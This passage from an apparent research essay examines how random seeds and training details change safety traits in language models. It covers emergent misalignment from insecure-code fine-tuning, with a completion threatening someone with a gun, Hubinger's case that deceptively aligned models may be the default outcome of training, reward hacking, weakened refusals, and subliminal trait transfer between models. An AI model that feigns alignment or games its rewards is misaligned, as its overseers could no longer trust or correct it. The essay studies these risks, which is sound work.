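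*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how reliably fine-tuning on insecure code causes misalignment in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. For each model and each of two seeds, the researchers fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. The secure copy served as a comparison because any fine-tuning can weaken alignment somewhat. Each copy then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times. For an opening about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, one model's secure copy ended the friendship, while its insecure copy described threatening the person with a gun. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured misalignment by how far the insecure copy's average score fell below the secure copy's.

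Five models showed a statistically significant effect with at least one seed:

| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

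Testing only the first seed would have shown emergent misalignment in two of the 12 models, and testing only the second would have shown it in five. These counts overstate the difference between the seeds. All ten differences in the table are in the same direction, and Llama's 0.99 with the first seed is almost as large as the 1.02 that counted as misalignment in Qwen3-235B. The seed seems to have changed the strength of the effect, which moved some models across the significance threshold.

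The second seed also gave the larger effect in all five models. If neither seed tended to do more damage, one of them would still give the larger effect in all five about one time in 16, so this could easily be luck. But the second seed may have put the training examples in an order that did more damage to every model, in which case the five comparisons would not be independent.

The timing of the damage also varied. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning early, since most models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. With the first seed, Qwen3-235B could train for 24 of 40 steps and learn 97% of the task before it became misaligned. With the second, it had to stop at step 12, when it had learned 75%. The difference was larger for truthfulness in DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. With one seed, the model learned the whole task before its truthfulness declined,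 and with the other it learned only 6%. Early stopping works in most cases, but a developer has to test its own checkpoints to find out when to stop and whether stopping will help.

With other training data, results vary less between runs. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became significantly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that versions of GPT-4o, trained with three seeds per dataset, became misaligned after bad advice in a range of subjects but not after good advice. Nearly every run on such bad advice may produce a misaligned model, in which case a prediction about the population also applies to a single model.

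The effects of small differences in data can be mistaken for random variation between runs. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the team matched their lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. Two laboratories that believe they are using the same recipe could therefore get different results because of a detail that neither recorded, and wrongly attribute the difference to the random seed.

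### A search that found no better run

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for variation in emergent misalignment and did not find much. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the weight updates are at each stage of training. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some periodically reset it and others cycled it up and down. They hoped one would produce a model that had learned the financial advice equally well but was less misaligned on other subjects.

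To check, the team compared pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss, meaning a closer fit to the financial data, and a better alignment score. The largest gap in alignment score within these pairs was small, and it shrank as the team added test questions. How misaligned a model was depended largely on how well it had learned the bad advice.

This is evidence against the premise that safety traits differ between runs of one recipe. Changing the schedule probably disturbs training more than changing the seed does, so if several schedules led to similar misalignment, several seeds might well have done the same. The result also suggests that some differences seen in smaller tests may disappear when researchers ask more questions.

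However, the search covered only one model and one dataset, and it did not vary the seed systematically. The runs also used different schedules, so their recipes were slightly different. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their runs all reached the same solution or different solutions with the same fault.

The result is compatible with the seed differences that Schreiber and Goldstein found. Training on risky financial advice misaligns models strongly, while training on insecure code does so only weakly in most open models. Random differences between runs matter little when a recipe strongly promotes a trait, but when the effect is weak, a small difference can determine whether the trait shows up in a test.

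### Which measures agree between runs

Runs of the same recipe score most alike on held-out examples of the task they trained on. In the BERT experiments, these scores differed by only a few points, while results on some stress tests differed by 40 points or more out of 100. Madaan and colleagues measured seed noise in the benchmark scores of much larger models. But developers select recipes using this kind of test, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence about behaviours that nobody selected for.

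Models trained on the same recipe seem to behave alike when the training data strongly favour one behaviour, and to differ when the data are about equally compatible with several. This division doesn't follow the one between capabilities and safety traits. The BERT models varied enormously in telling subject from object, a basic language skill, while all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned. The direction of an effect is also more stable than its size. Fine-tuning weakened refusals in every pairing that Fraser and colleagues tried, and swapping pronouns reduced bias in most of the base models that Sellam and colleagues treated, but in both cases the amount differed from run to run.

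Agreement among a handful of runs is weak evidence that a trait is stable. Suppose a recipe produces deceptive models a fifth of the time. Two runs will both produce honest models 64% of the time (0.8²), three runs 51%, and five runs 33%. The BERT studies had enough runs to catch rare outcomes, but the recent studies of safety traits used two to five seeds and could easily have missed a trait this common.

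The recent experiments also repeated only the part of training that uses less compute. Fraser and colleagues, Itzhak and colleagues, and Schreiber and Goldstein all started from fixed pretrained models and used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. None of them repeated reinforcement learning, during which a model may learn to earn a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated (reward hacking). Among the studies of modern chatbots discussed so far, only the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues compared the safety of models from different pretraining seeds, and its models had at most a billion weights.

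## Why would the same recipe produce different traits?

Two runs of one recipe share their data, architecture and objective, so these can't explain why the finished models differ. The small random choices set by the seed have no obvious connection to refusals or gender stereotypes, so something in training must turn small differences into large ones. However, some differences that look random come from unreported details of the recipe, which a new seed would not change.

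### High and low path dependence

Path dependence is the degree to which the final model depends on the course training took. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses the concept to ask whether training will produce deceptively aligned models. Such a model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training because it expects that doing so will let it pursue that goal later.

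During training, a deceptively aligned model acts exactly like one that shares its developers' aims, so the data can't determine which one training produces. That depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In Hubinger's example from image recognition, one class of training images contains only blue objects of one shape, and the other only red objects of another shape. A network could sort them by colour or by shape, but in practice it always learns to use colour.

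Under low path dependence, every run of a recipe reaches essentially the same solution, whatever happens along the way. Under high path dependence, runs of the same recipe can produce very different models, because what a model learns early affects what it can easily learn next. Hubinger finds evidence for both. For high path dependence, he cites McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models and the many reinforcement-learning setups that succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For low path dependence, he cites grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic makes no progress for a long time and then learns exactly the right algorithm. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that training reaches a given solution about as often as drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data.

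Hubinger argues that under high path dependence, whether a model becomes deceptive depends on the order of events in training. Early on, the model picks up proxies, which are rough stand-ins for what its developers want. For example, an agent in a video game may learn to run to the right because the coin it should collect is always at the right edge. Later, the model learns about the world, including that it is in training. If training has already perfected the proxies by then, deception would not improve the model's score, and the model stays aligned. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely because training improves the proxies and the model's knowledge of the world at the same time.

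If the proxies are still flawed when the model comes to understand its training, training can raise its score in two ways. It can replace the proxies with a pointer to whatever the developers want, which takes many small corrections to get right. Or it can turn a flawed proxy into a long-term goal. A model whose goal is to collect coins forever, and which has learned that training will alter it if it misbehaves, has a reason to do exactly what its developers want for now. Hubinger considers this the easier path because one fairly simple change produces the whole improvement at once. After that, training puts almost no pressure on the goal to change.

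If path dependence is low, the outcome of training depends only on the properties of the finished algorithm. Hubinger considers two of them, simplicity (how little the weights have to specify) and speed (how little computation the model needs for an answer). An aligned model's weights must specify the developers' complicated aims, or a reliable pointer to them. A deceptive model is simpler because it can have any simple long-term goal and work out from that goal how to behave as its developers want. That extra reasoning makes it slower, though. Hubinger expects simplicity to matter more than speed. He concludes that deception is the default outcome whether path dependence is high or low, and thinks low path dependence is slightly more likely.

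If Hubinger is right that training produces deceptive models by default, and path dependence is low, nearly every run would produce one, so the argument from a sample of one would not apply to deception. If path dependence is high, "default" means only that most paths lead to deception, and a developer's run could be an exception. Hubinger says it is unclear how strongly training favours deceptive models.

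Although high path dependence makes the recipe less informative about the final model, it helps a developer by making the run's own history more informative. Hubinger suggests inspecting a model's proxies early in training, before there is a deceptive model that might hide them. Under low path dependence, this check would reveal little about the final model, because later training could overwrite whatever it found.

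Researchers can test the two pictures by training with different seeds and checking whether the models differ and, if so, whether they fall into distinct clusters. They can also stop a run halfway and try to predict how the final model will behave, or push a half-trained model towards a different solution and see whether further training undoes the push. How much path dependence there is may vary between recipes. In pretraining, a model reads the same corpus whatever it has learned so far, but in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts, so an early habit influences what it practises later.

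### Separate valleys

Training is like walking downhill through a landscape where each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the data. If several valleys are equally deep, a small difference early in training could determine which one a run ends up in.

To find out whether two trained models lie in the same valley, researchers blend their weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each blend. For models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and loss function L, the height of the barrier between them is:

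B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

Here α runs from 0 to 1 and sets the proportions of the blend. If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the worst blend has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.4. If no blend is worse than the models, there is no barrier on the straight line between them.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to McCoy and colleagues' BERT models. It compared the five models that did best on sentence pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut with the five that did worst. Models within each group blended well with one another, but blends of a good model and a bad one had a higher loss, even on ordinary examples of the training task, where all ten models performed about equally well.

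The team then sorted all 100 models into two clusters using a refined version of the barrier measure. The 12 models in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy on the overlap test, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster. On ordinary examples, the averages were 83.9% and 84.4%. The 12 models treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The others used grammar but tended to misuse it, for instance by accepting any second sentence that formed a grammatical unit within the first. The two valleys therefore correspond to two kinds of shortcut, and neither contains models that fully understand the task.

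These clusters account for only some of the variation between runs. Accuracy on the overlap test had a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger cluster alone, so knowing a model's cluster would still leave a wide range of possible accuracies.

Juneja and colleagues also followed 100 runs on another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. As training went on, some models near the border between clusters drifted into the larger one, while those near the centre of a cluster settled more firmly into it. For most of these runs, a check partway through training would have predicted the final model well, as expected under high path dependence.

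But fine-tuning does not always produce separate valleys. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models lay outside the main valley, and it did better than the rest on unfamiliar sentences. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but longer pretraining and slightly different settings, formed no clear clusters. BERT's clusters also largely disappeared when the team trained the small added classifier before the rest of the network. A developer can therefore sometimes change how much the outcome depends on luck, but would need repeated runs to discover that it had.

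Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where the BERT models diverge. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, using the ten best and the ten worst models on the overlap test. Joining them early in the network barely lowered accuracy, whichever models they combined. Joining them in the last quarter lowered accuracy significantly only when they combined a good model with a bad one. The fine-tuned models had evidently kept much of their common base, which models from separate pretraining runs don't have, and diverged only near the output.

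### A difference of one weight

The valleys explain how runs can end in different places, but not how a seed determines which valley a run enters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a difference is enough to separate two runs. They trained a small image classifier for a while, made a copy, altered the copy's weights slightly and trained both networks on the same images in the same order. Any difference between the finished networks therefore came from that alteration.

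At the start of training, changing a single weight could produce a large barrier between the finished networks. Half a percent of the way through, changes of the same size had much less effect. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about a tenth the scale of the network's initial random weights, still made a difference.

Two networks separated by a barrier may still compute the same function, with their neurons in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore rearranged one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as they could, but the barriers remained. They concluded that the networks had probably learned different functions, although a better matching method might find an arrangement that removes the barriers.

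Using wider, shallower networks and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start reduced this early sensitivity but did not eliminate it. The comparison with chaos theory in the paper's title is only partly apt, because the gap between these networks did not grow exponentially, as small differences do in simple chaotic systems.

This sensitivity helps explain why engineers cannot know in advance which traits a seed will produce. But it would not lead to different traits if the models in every valley had the same dispositions. Kwok and colleagues measured barriers and internal representations, not traits, and their networks reached similar accuracy. The evidence linking valleys to behaviour comes from the BERT experiments, in which models in different valleys relied on different shortcuts.

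Pretrained networks proved far more stable than newly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always increase stability, so chance may still play a part in post-training. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned one of the BERT models released by Sellam and colleagues, starting from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest for the final checkpoint. OLMo, a model with billions of weights, also became less stable with longer pretraining when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suspect that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle when the task changes.

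### Gradual odds and sudden jumps

Some abilities, called emergent, seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers disagree about what causes these jumps. Some think a model must reach a certain size before it can learn the ability. Others think the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, propose that the probability of learning the ability rises gradually with size, while each model either learns it or doesn't.

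They tested this first on addition. They trained small language models of various sizes, with 200 different seeds at each size, on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of models that could handle the longer sums and one of models that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of runs scoring above 20% rose mostly gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size. A researcher who trained one model at each size would probably have seen a similar jump.

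Gradually rising odds of success can look like a threshold. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing model sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size will see a single clean jump from failure to success 57% of the time, and it could come at any of the four steps. In another 41% of cases, the ability will appear and then disappear at least once as the models grow.

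Zhao and colleagues found such differences in a second task, counting upwards from one number to another. They trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers, tested them on sequences of 60, and used 250 seeds at each model size. One seed gave a curve that jumped at a particular size, while another gave a nearly straight line. A larger network needs a different set of starting weights, so a seed number has no consistent meaning across model sizes. Each curve was therefore in effect a series of independent draws.

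As the models became wider, average accuracy on the counting task fell and then rose again, but the average among successful runs rose throughout. The overall average fell because wider models were for a time less likely to succeed. Someone who saw only the overall average could have wrongly concluded that the extra width was making every model worse.

Real thresholds also exist. Models with a single layer never learned to count beyond the training length, however wide they were. In the addition task, highly successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers or a width of two attention heads (the units that set a layer's width), well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Success becomes possible at that first threshold, but the jump in a single series of runs depends partly on luck.

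To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure. For each sum, they took the largest loss on any single token of the correct answer, then averaged this over all the sums. They used the largest loss because a model that fails on a long sum may get only one digit wrong, and averaging over all the digits would hide the mistake. The scores still formed two clusters.

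The team could not afford to pretrain a modern language model many times, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further. They trained on different mixtures of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. For each mixture, they did 80 training runs, each starting from a different set of random values.

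With 5% exam questions, most of the 80 models scored close to zero because they did not produce answers in the required format. With 10%, the models split into one cluster near zero and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around the guessing level or better. The continuous loss on the exam also showed more than one cluster at 10% (p < 0.001). The loss on all the training text had a single smooth peak, so a developer monitoring only that loss would have missed the split. Larger models, with 1.5 billion weights, split at smaller shares of exam questions.

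All 80 of these models kept most of the original network, so they differ from models that a new pretraining run would produce. The failing cluster also had a fairly superficial problem with the format of its answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to learn everything in their data, so abilities compete and the starting weights influence which ones a model learns.

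The same paper's experiment with English grammar is closer to the question of deceptive alignment. The models learned to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit every such example. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training set also contained statements for the models to copy, and the team varied how many of these had a nested structure that favours the correct rule.

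When 90% of the copied sentences were nested, most of the 80 six-layer models applied the correct rule to nearly all the test sentences, but some applied the wrong one to nearly all of them. Three-layer models formed a single cluster at around 70%, apparently because they were too small to follow either rule consistently. Even when every copied sentence was nested, the models split into two groups.

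Hubinger's deceptive and aligned models also behave identically on all training data. In his example with colours and shapes, every run resolves the ambiguity the same way, while in the grammar experiment different runs resolve it differently. Ambiguous data therefore allow both low and high path dependence, and researchers have to test which one a recipe has. For deceptive alignment, that would mean training many models and being able to tell which were deceptive.

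If deception behaved like the grammar rules, a theory could correctly predict that the share of deceptive models would rise slowly with each generation. A developer that trains one model per generation could still go from an honest model to a deceptive one in a single generation. It might then look for a change in the recipe to explain the difference, even though the difference was mostly due to chance.

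### Chance and overlooked details of the recipe

A model can also have a trait that nobody predicted even though almost every run of its recipe would produce it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175% and its use of "gremlin" rose 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increase did not seem alarming at the time. It became much larger with GPT-5.4.

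Investigators then noticed that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose for ChatGPT. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were mentioned about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. Its instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

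To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI looked at the model's reinforcement learning. The company compared how each reward had scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins and answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as the creatures became more common in answers with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. In this account, the reward favoured playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model began to produce more of them, and some of its answers then became examples for later fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained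 many goblins and gremlins, and investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

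Retraining GPT-5.5 with a new seed would probably have produced the same habit, because the fine-tuning examples would have been the same. OpenAI does not report such a test, but the habit persisted across several models, which suggests that it did not depend on chance in a single run. These models are not independent evidence, however, since later ones may have learned from the outputs of earlier ones.

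Chance may still have played a part early on. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces at least occasionally. If the model's early attempts had included more wizards and fewer goblins, it might have acquired a different habit. Once its answers entered the training data, though, any accident in that model became part of the recipe for the next.

A coarse description of the recipe, such as "a large language model with reinforcement learning for several personalities", would not have been enough to predict goblins. A good theory might have predicted that such training often leaves a model with some odd verbal habit, but not which one. To predict this habit, someone would have had to examine what the Nerdy reward favoured.

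The law of total variance can also separate chance from overlooked detail. Let *D* be a coarse description that many complete recipes *R* would fit, and let *Y* be a model's score on some trait:

Var(*Y* | *D*) = Var(E[*Y* | *R*] | *D*) + E[Var(*Y* | *R*) | *D*]

The first term on the right is the variation between complete recipes that fit the description. It shrinks as the description becomes more detailed. The goblins are an example of this kind of variation. The second term is the average variation between runs of the same complete recipe, which no further detail about the recipe would remove.

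Suppose that 30% of the models that fit some description have a harmful trait. Perhaps three recipes in ten always produce the trait and the others never do. A developer with a bad recipe then couldn't remove the trait by changing the seed, but might find the cause by studying its data and rewards. Or every recipe might produce the trait in 30% of runs. Studying the data and rewards then wouldn't reveal whether a particular model has the trait, but a new run would avoid it 70% of the time. In both cases, the forecast for a model is 30% if nothing else is known about it.

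Chance and overlooked detail can be hard to tell apart, as the unmatched answer lengths in Rao and colleagues' experiment showed. The difference is that an engineer can examine a reward and find out what it favours, whereas the only known way to find out what a seed does is to train with it, even when developers have recorded the seed. Better records and more careful study of the data can therefore improve predictions about a single model, but only for traits that come from the recipe.

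The goblins show that a population-level prediction can miss a trait in a particular model because the population is too broad. A theory that covers all models with a certain kind of post-training averages over thousands of choices like the Nerdy reward, while the developer's model results from one particular set of them. The goblins are therefore not evidence that traits differ between runs of the same recipe.

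## Why do many models built on one base count as few?

A developer that cannot justify a second pretraining run can still repeat post-training, which may take far less compute. For models with a billion weights, Chang and colleagues used about 745 chip-hours to repeat pretraining and about 30 to repeat post-training. At those rates, ten finished models from one base take about 1,050 chip-hours, while ten from separate pretraining runs take about 7,750. The ten from one base provide less information about the recipe, though, because they all share the chance effects of the same pretraining run. How much less depends on how much of a trait comes from the base.

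### Refusals in 150 related models

Chang and colleagues designed their study to separate the effects of the data, the pretraining run and post-training. They used 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection, with three models for each of 25 recipes that differ in their training text. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 finished models. The safety training began with example answers, including refusals, and continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the other.

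The team then sent each model 3,212 harmful requests, 20 times each, and used another model to judge which answers were refusals. Each model's profile is a list of how often it complied with each request. If the same requests tend to succeed with two models, their profiles correlate strongly. Because 20 answers give only a rough compliance rate, even identical models would not correlate perfectly, so the team corrected for this noise.

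| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Some requests are easy for any model to refuse and others are hard, so even models trained on different data agree considerably.

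A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify its base. The team took one finished model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for its sibling among the other 75 models by comparing profiles. Every match was correct, and 98% were still correct when the profiles covered only 50 randomly chosen requests. The same method was much worse at identifying the recipe. Using profiles averaged over two of a recipe's three bases, it assigned models from the third base to the right recipe in 24 of 50 cases.

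If the judge made the same mistakes on similar answers, it could have made models with a common base look more alike than they were. Two members of the team therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. Sharing a base raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156 under their labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and by 0.203 under the judge's labels for the same answers. The team also repeated part of the experiment with different safety data and found almost the same effect of sharing a base. But all the models had the same architecture, and none went through reinforcement learning.

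### The same seed twice

Two runs with the same seed can still produce different base models. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same data, seed and starting weights. After safety training, models from the original run and its two repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, slightly above the 0.814 for runs of that recipe with different seeds and far below the 0.985 for models that share a base.

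Runs with the same seed diverge because the chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes how the sums round. In a short test, the weights of two same-seed runs already differed by about 2.5 parts in a million after the first step, and by about 2% by step 100. At the end of a full run, the distance between the first repeat and the original was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. Kwok and colleagues had found image classifiers similarly sensitive to tiny changes.

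The repeats also used different hardware and software from the original, but this does not seem to explain the result, because the two repeats differed from each other only in rounding and correlated at 0.851. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, brought no measurable benefit. Even the small advantage of a common seed may not be general, because on harmless requests the original and the first repeat agreed less than runs with different seeds did.

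So finished models resemble each other because they share one particular run, not because they share a seed. With Microsoft AI's deterministic pretraining, repeating a run with the same seed would produce the same model as long as the hardware and software stayed the same. If a developer without such a system published its seed, data and code, an outsider who repeated the run would still get a model that refuses different requests than the original does.

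### How often a model complies

Two models can comply equally often but with different requests, much as two students can get the same exam mark with different mistakes. The recipe had little influence on which requests a model refused, but it mattered more for the overall compliance rate. Chang and colleagues divided the variance in that rate between three sources, as the law of total variance allows:

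| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide and overlap, so the order of the three is uncertain. On the central estimates, a perfect theory of how data affects compliance would explain about half the variance but narrow the likely range for a single model by only 29%.

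The variation within recipes can mislead a laboratory that compares two recipes by training one model from each. Chang and colleagues found that such a comparison ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from the averages over all six models of each recipe 23.4% of the time. This probably understates the risk, because each single model also counted towards its recipe's average.

A single model's compliance rate estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the differences between the recipes' averages. With three base models per recipe, each post-trained once, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. These figures use an automatic judge's labels, which overstate compliance. The average rate was 52.8% according to those labels, but an audit of them lowered it to 27.8%.

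### How many independent models is a family worth?

Statisticians have a standard way to describe samples whose members resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate an average equally well. Suppose a developer post-trains *m* models from one base and measures a trait in each. The score of model *i* is:

*Yᵢ* = μ + *B* + *Pᵢ*

Here μ is the recipe's true average, *B* is the deviation that comes from the base, and *Pᵢ* is the deviation that comes from post-training. *B* is the same for all *m* models, while each has its own *Pᵢ*. Averaging the scores reduces the post-training part but leaves *B* untouched. If the two parts have variances σ_B² and σ_P², the variance of the average is:

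Var(Ȳ) = σ_B² + σ_P²/*m*

Let σ² be the total variance, σ_B² + σ_P², and let ρ = σ_B²/σ² be the share of it that comes from the base. This share is also the correlation between the scores of two models from the same base. The formula then becomes:

Var(Ȳ) = σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]/*m*

The average of *n* fully independent models would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

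*n* = *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

ρ ranges from 0, when the base has no influence and every model counts in full, to 1, when the base determines everything and a thousand models count as one. For values in between, the effective sample size rises towards 1/ρ as the number of models grows, but never exceeds it.

Chang and colleagues do not calculate this number, but the shares they report give an estimate for compliance rates in their 1B models. Within a recipe, the base accounts for 32 of the remaining 51 percentage points of variance, so ρ is 32/51, or about 0.63:

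| Models post-trained from one base | Independent models they are worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 |

Models built on one base would count as at most 1.6 independent models, no matter how many there were. This estimate is uncertain because the shares used to calculate it are uncertain. Pairing the low end of one share's interval with the high end of the other's gives a ρ of 0.30 or 0.84, depending on which is low. The limit is 3.3 independent models at the lower ρ and 1.2 at the higher.

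Even an unlimited number of post-training runs on one base would leave an error of about 2.7 percentage points in the estimate of the recipe's average. Three base models with one post-training run each gave a smaller error of 1.99 points.

Repeating only post-training also hides most of the variation. The spread among models from one base reflects post-training alone, which accounts for 19/51, or about 37%, of the variance within a recipe. A laboratory that trained ten such models would underestimate the standard deviation between runs by about 39%. It could not detect the error from its own data, because the base model's contribution is the same in all ten.

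The value of ρ depends on the trait. For the pattern of refusals, models of one recipe fell 0.189 short of perfect agreement, and sharing a base closed 0.173 of that gap. If we treat this fraction, 92%, as ρ, ten models on one base count as about 1.1 independent models. For gender stereotypes in BERT, the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues suggest a ρ of about 0.3, so ten fine-tuned models count as about 2.7.

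Nobody has measured ρ for deceptiveness, and it could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Longer post-training with reinforcement learning might add more variation than reordering examples did in Chang and colleagues' experiment, which would lower ρ.

### Differences that appear only in later training

A base model can also pass on a tendency that tests at the start of post-training do not detect. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly trained 1B model, which had been trained on 49 billion tokens, and continued its pretraining in six separate branches. Each branch was trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total. One branch used ordinary web pages, and another used safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them). The other four used filtered web pages, mathematics, synthetic educational text, or writing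 about how AI should behave.

All six branches then received the same instruction training, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards they scored within about one point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

The two branches diverged in the next stage, a round of DPO aimed at helpfulness that weakened refusals as a side effect. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the branch trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the branch trained on safety text. Similarly, Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned to do it about 59% of the time, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and by 6.1 in the safety branch.

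The order of the training text also mattered. Of two models trained on the same safety text and filtered web pages, the one trained on the safety text last kept more of its refusals on all three tests. On one test, it lost 2.6 points, while the other model lost 12.7.

These branches differed in their data, so the experiment shows the effect of a training recipe rather than chance. It matters here because it distinguishes how a model behaves now from how it will react to more training. Two base models could pass the same tests and still lead to different products, and every product of one base would inherit the same hidden susceptibility. Chang and colleagues' bases may also have differed in this way, but their experiment did not test for it.

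The effect depended on the relative size of the final stage. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had already read 4 trillion, the safety branch's advantage shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5. A final stage that adds only 0.01% more tokens is therefore probably harmless, but developers also use much larger ones, such as the mid-training of MAI-Base-1, which added about 12% to the tokens of its main run. It is unclear whether the result would hold in a model the size of MAI-Base-1.

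The safety branch did not show better judgement, because it also refused more of the harmless requests, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

### Traits that spread between siblings

The formula for effective sample size assumes that post-training runs on one base are independent. This assumption fails when one model is trained on another's output. MAI-Thinking-1, for instance, was trained on text from three specialist models, all built on MAI-Base-1.

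Such text can carry traits that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, and train a "student" model built on the same base on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

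Whether this happens depends heavily on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is a quirk of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and vanished when they trained all the weights.

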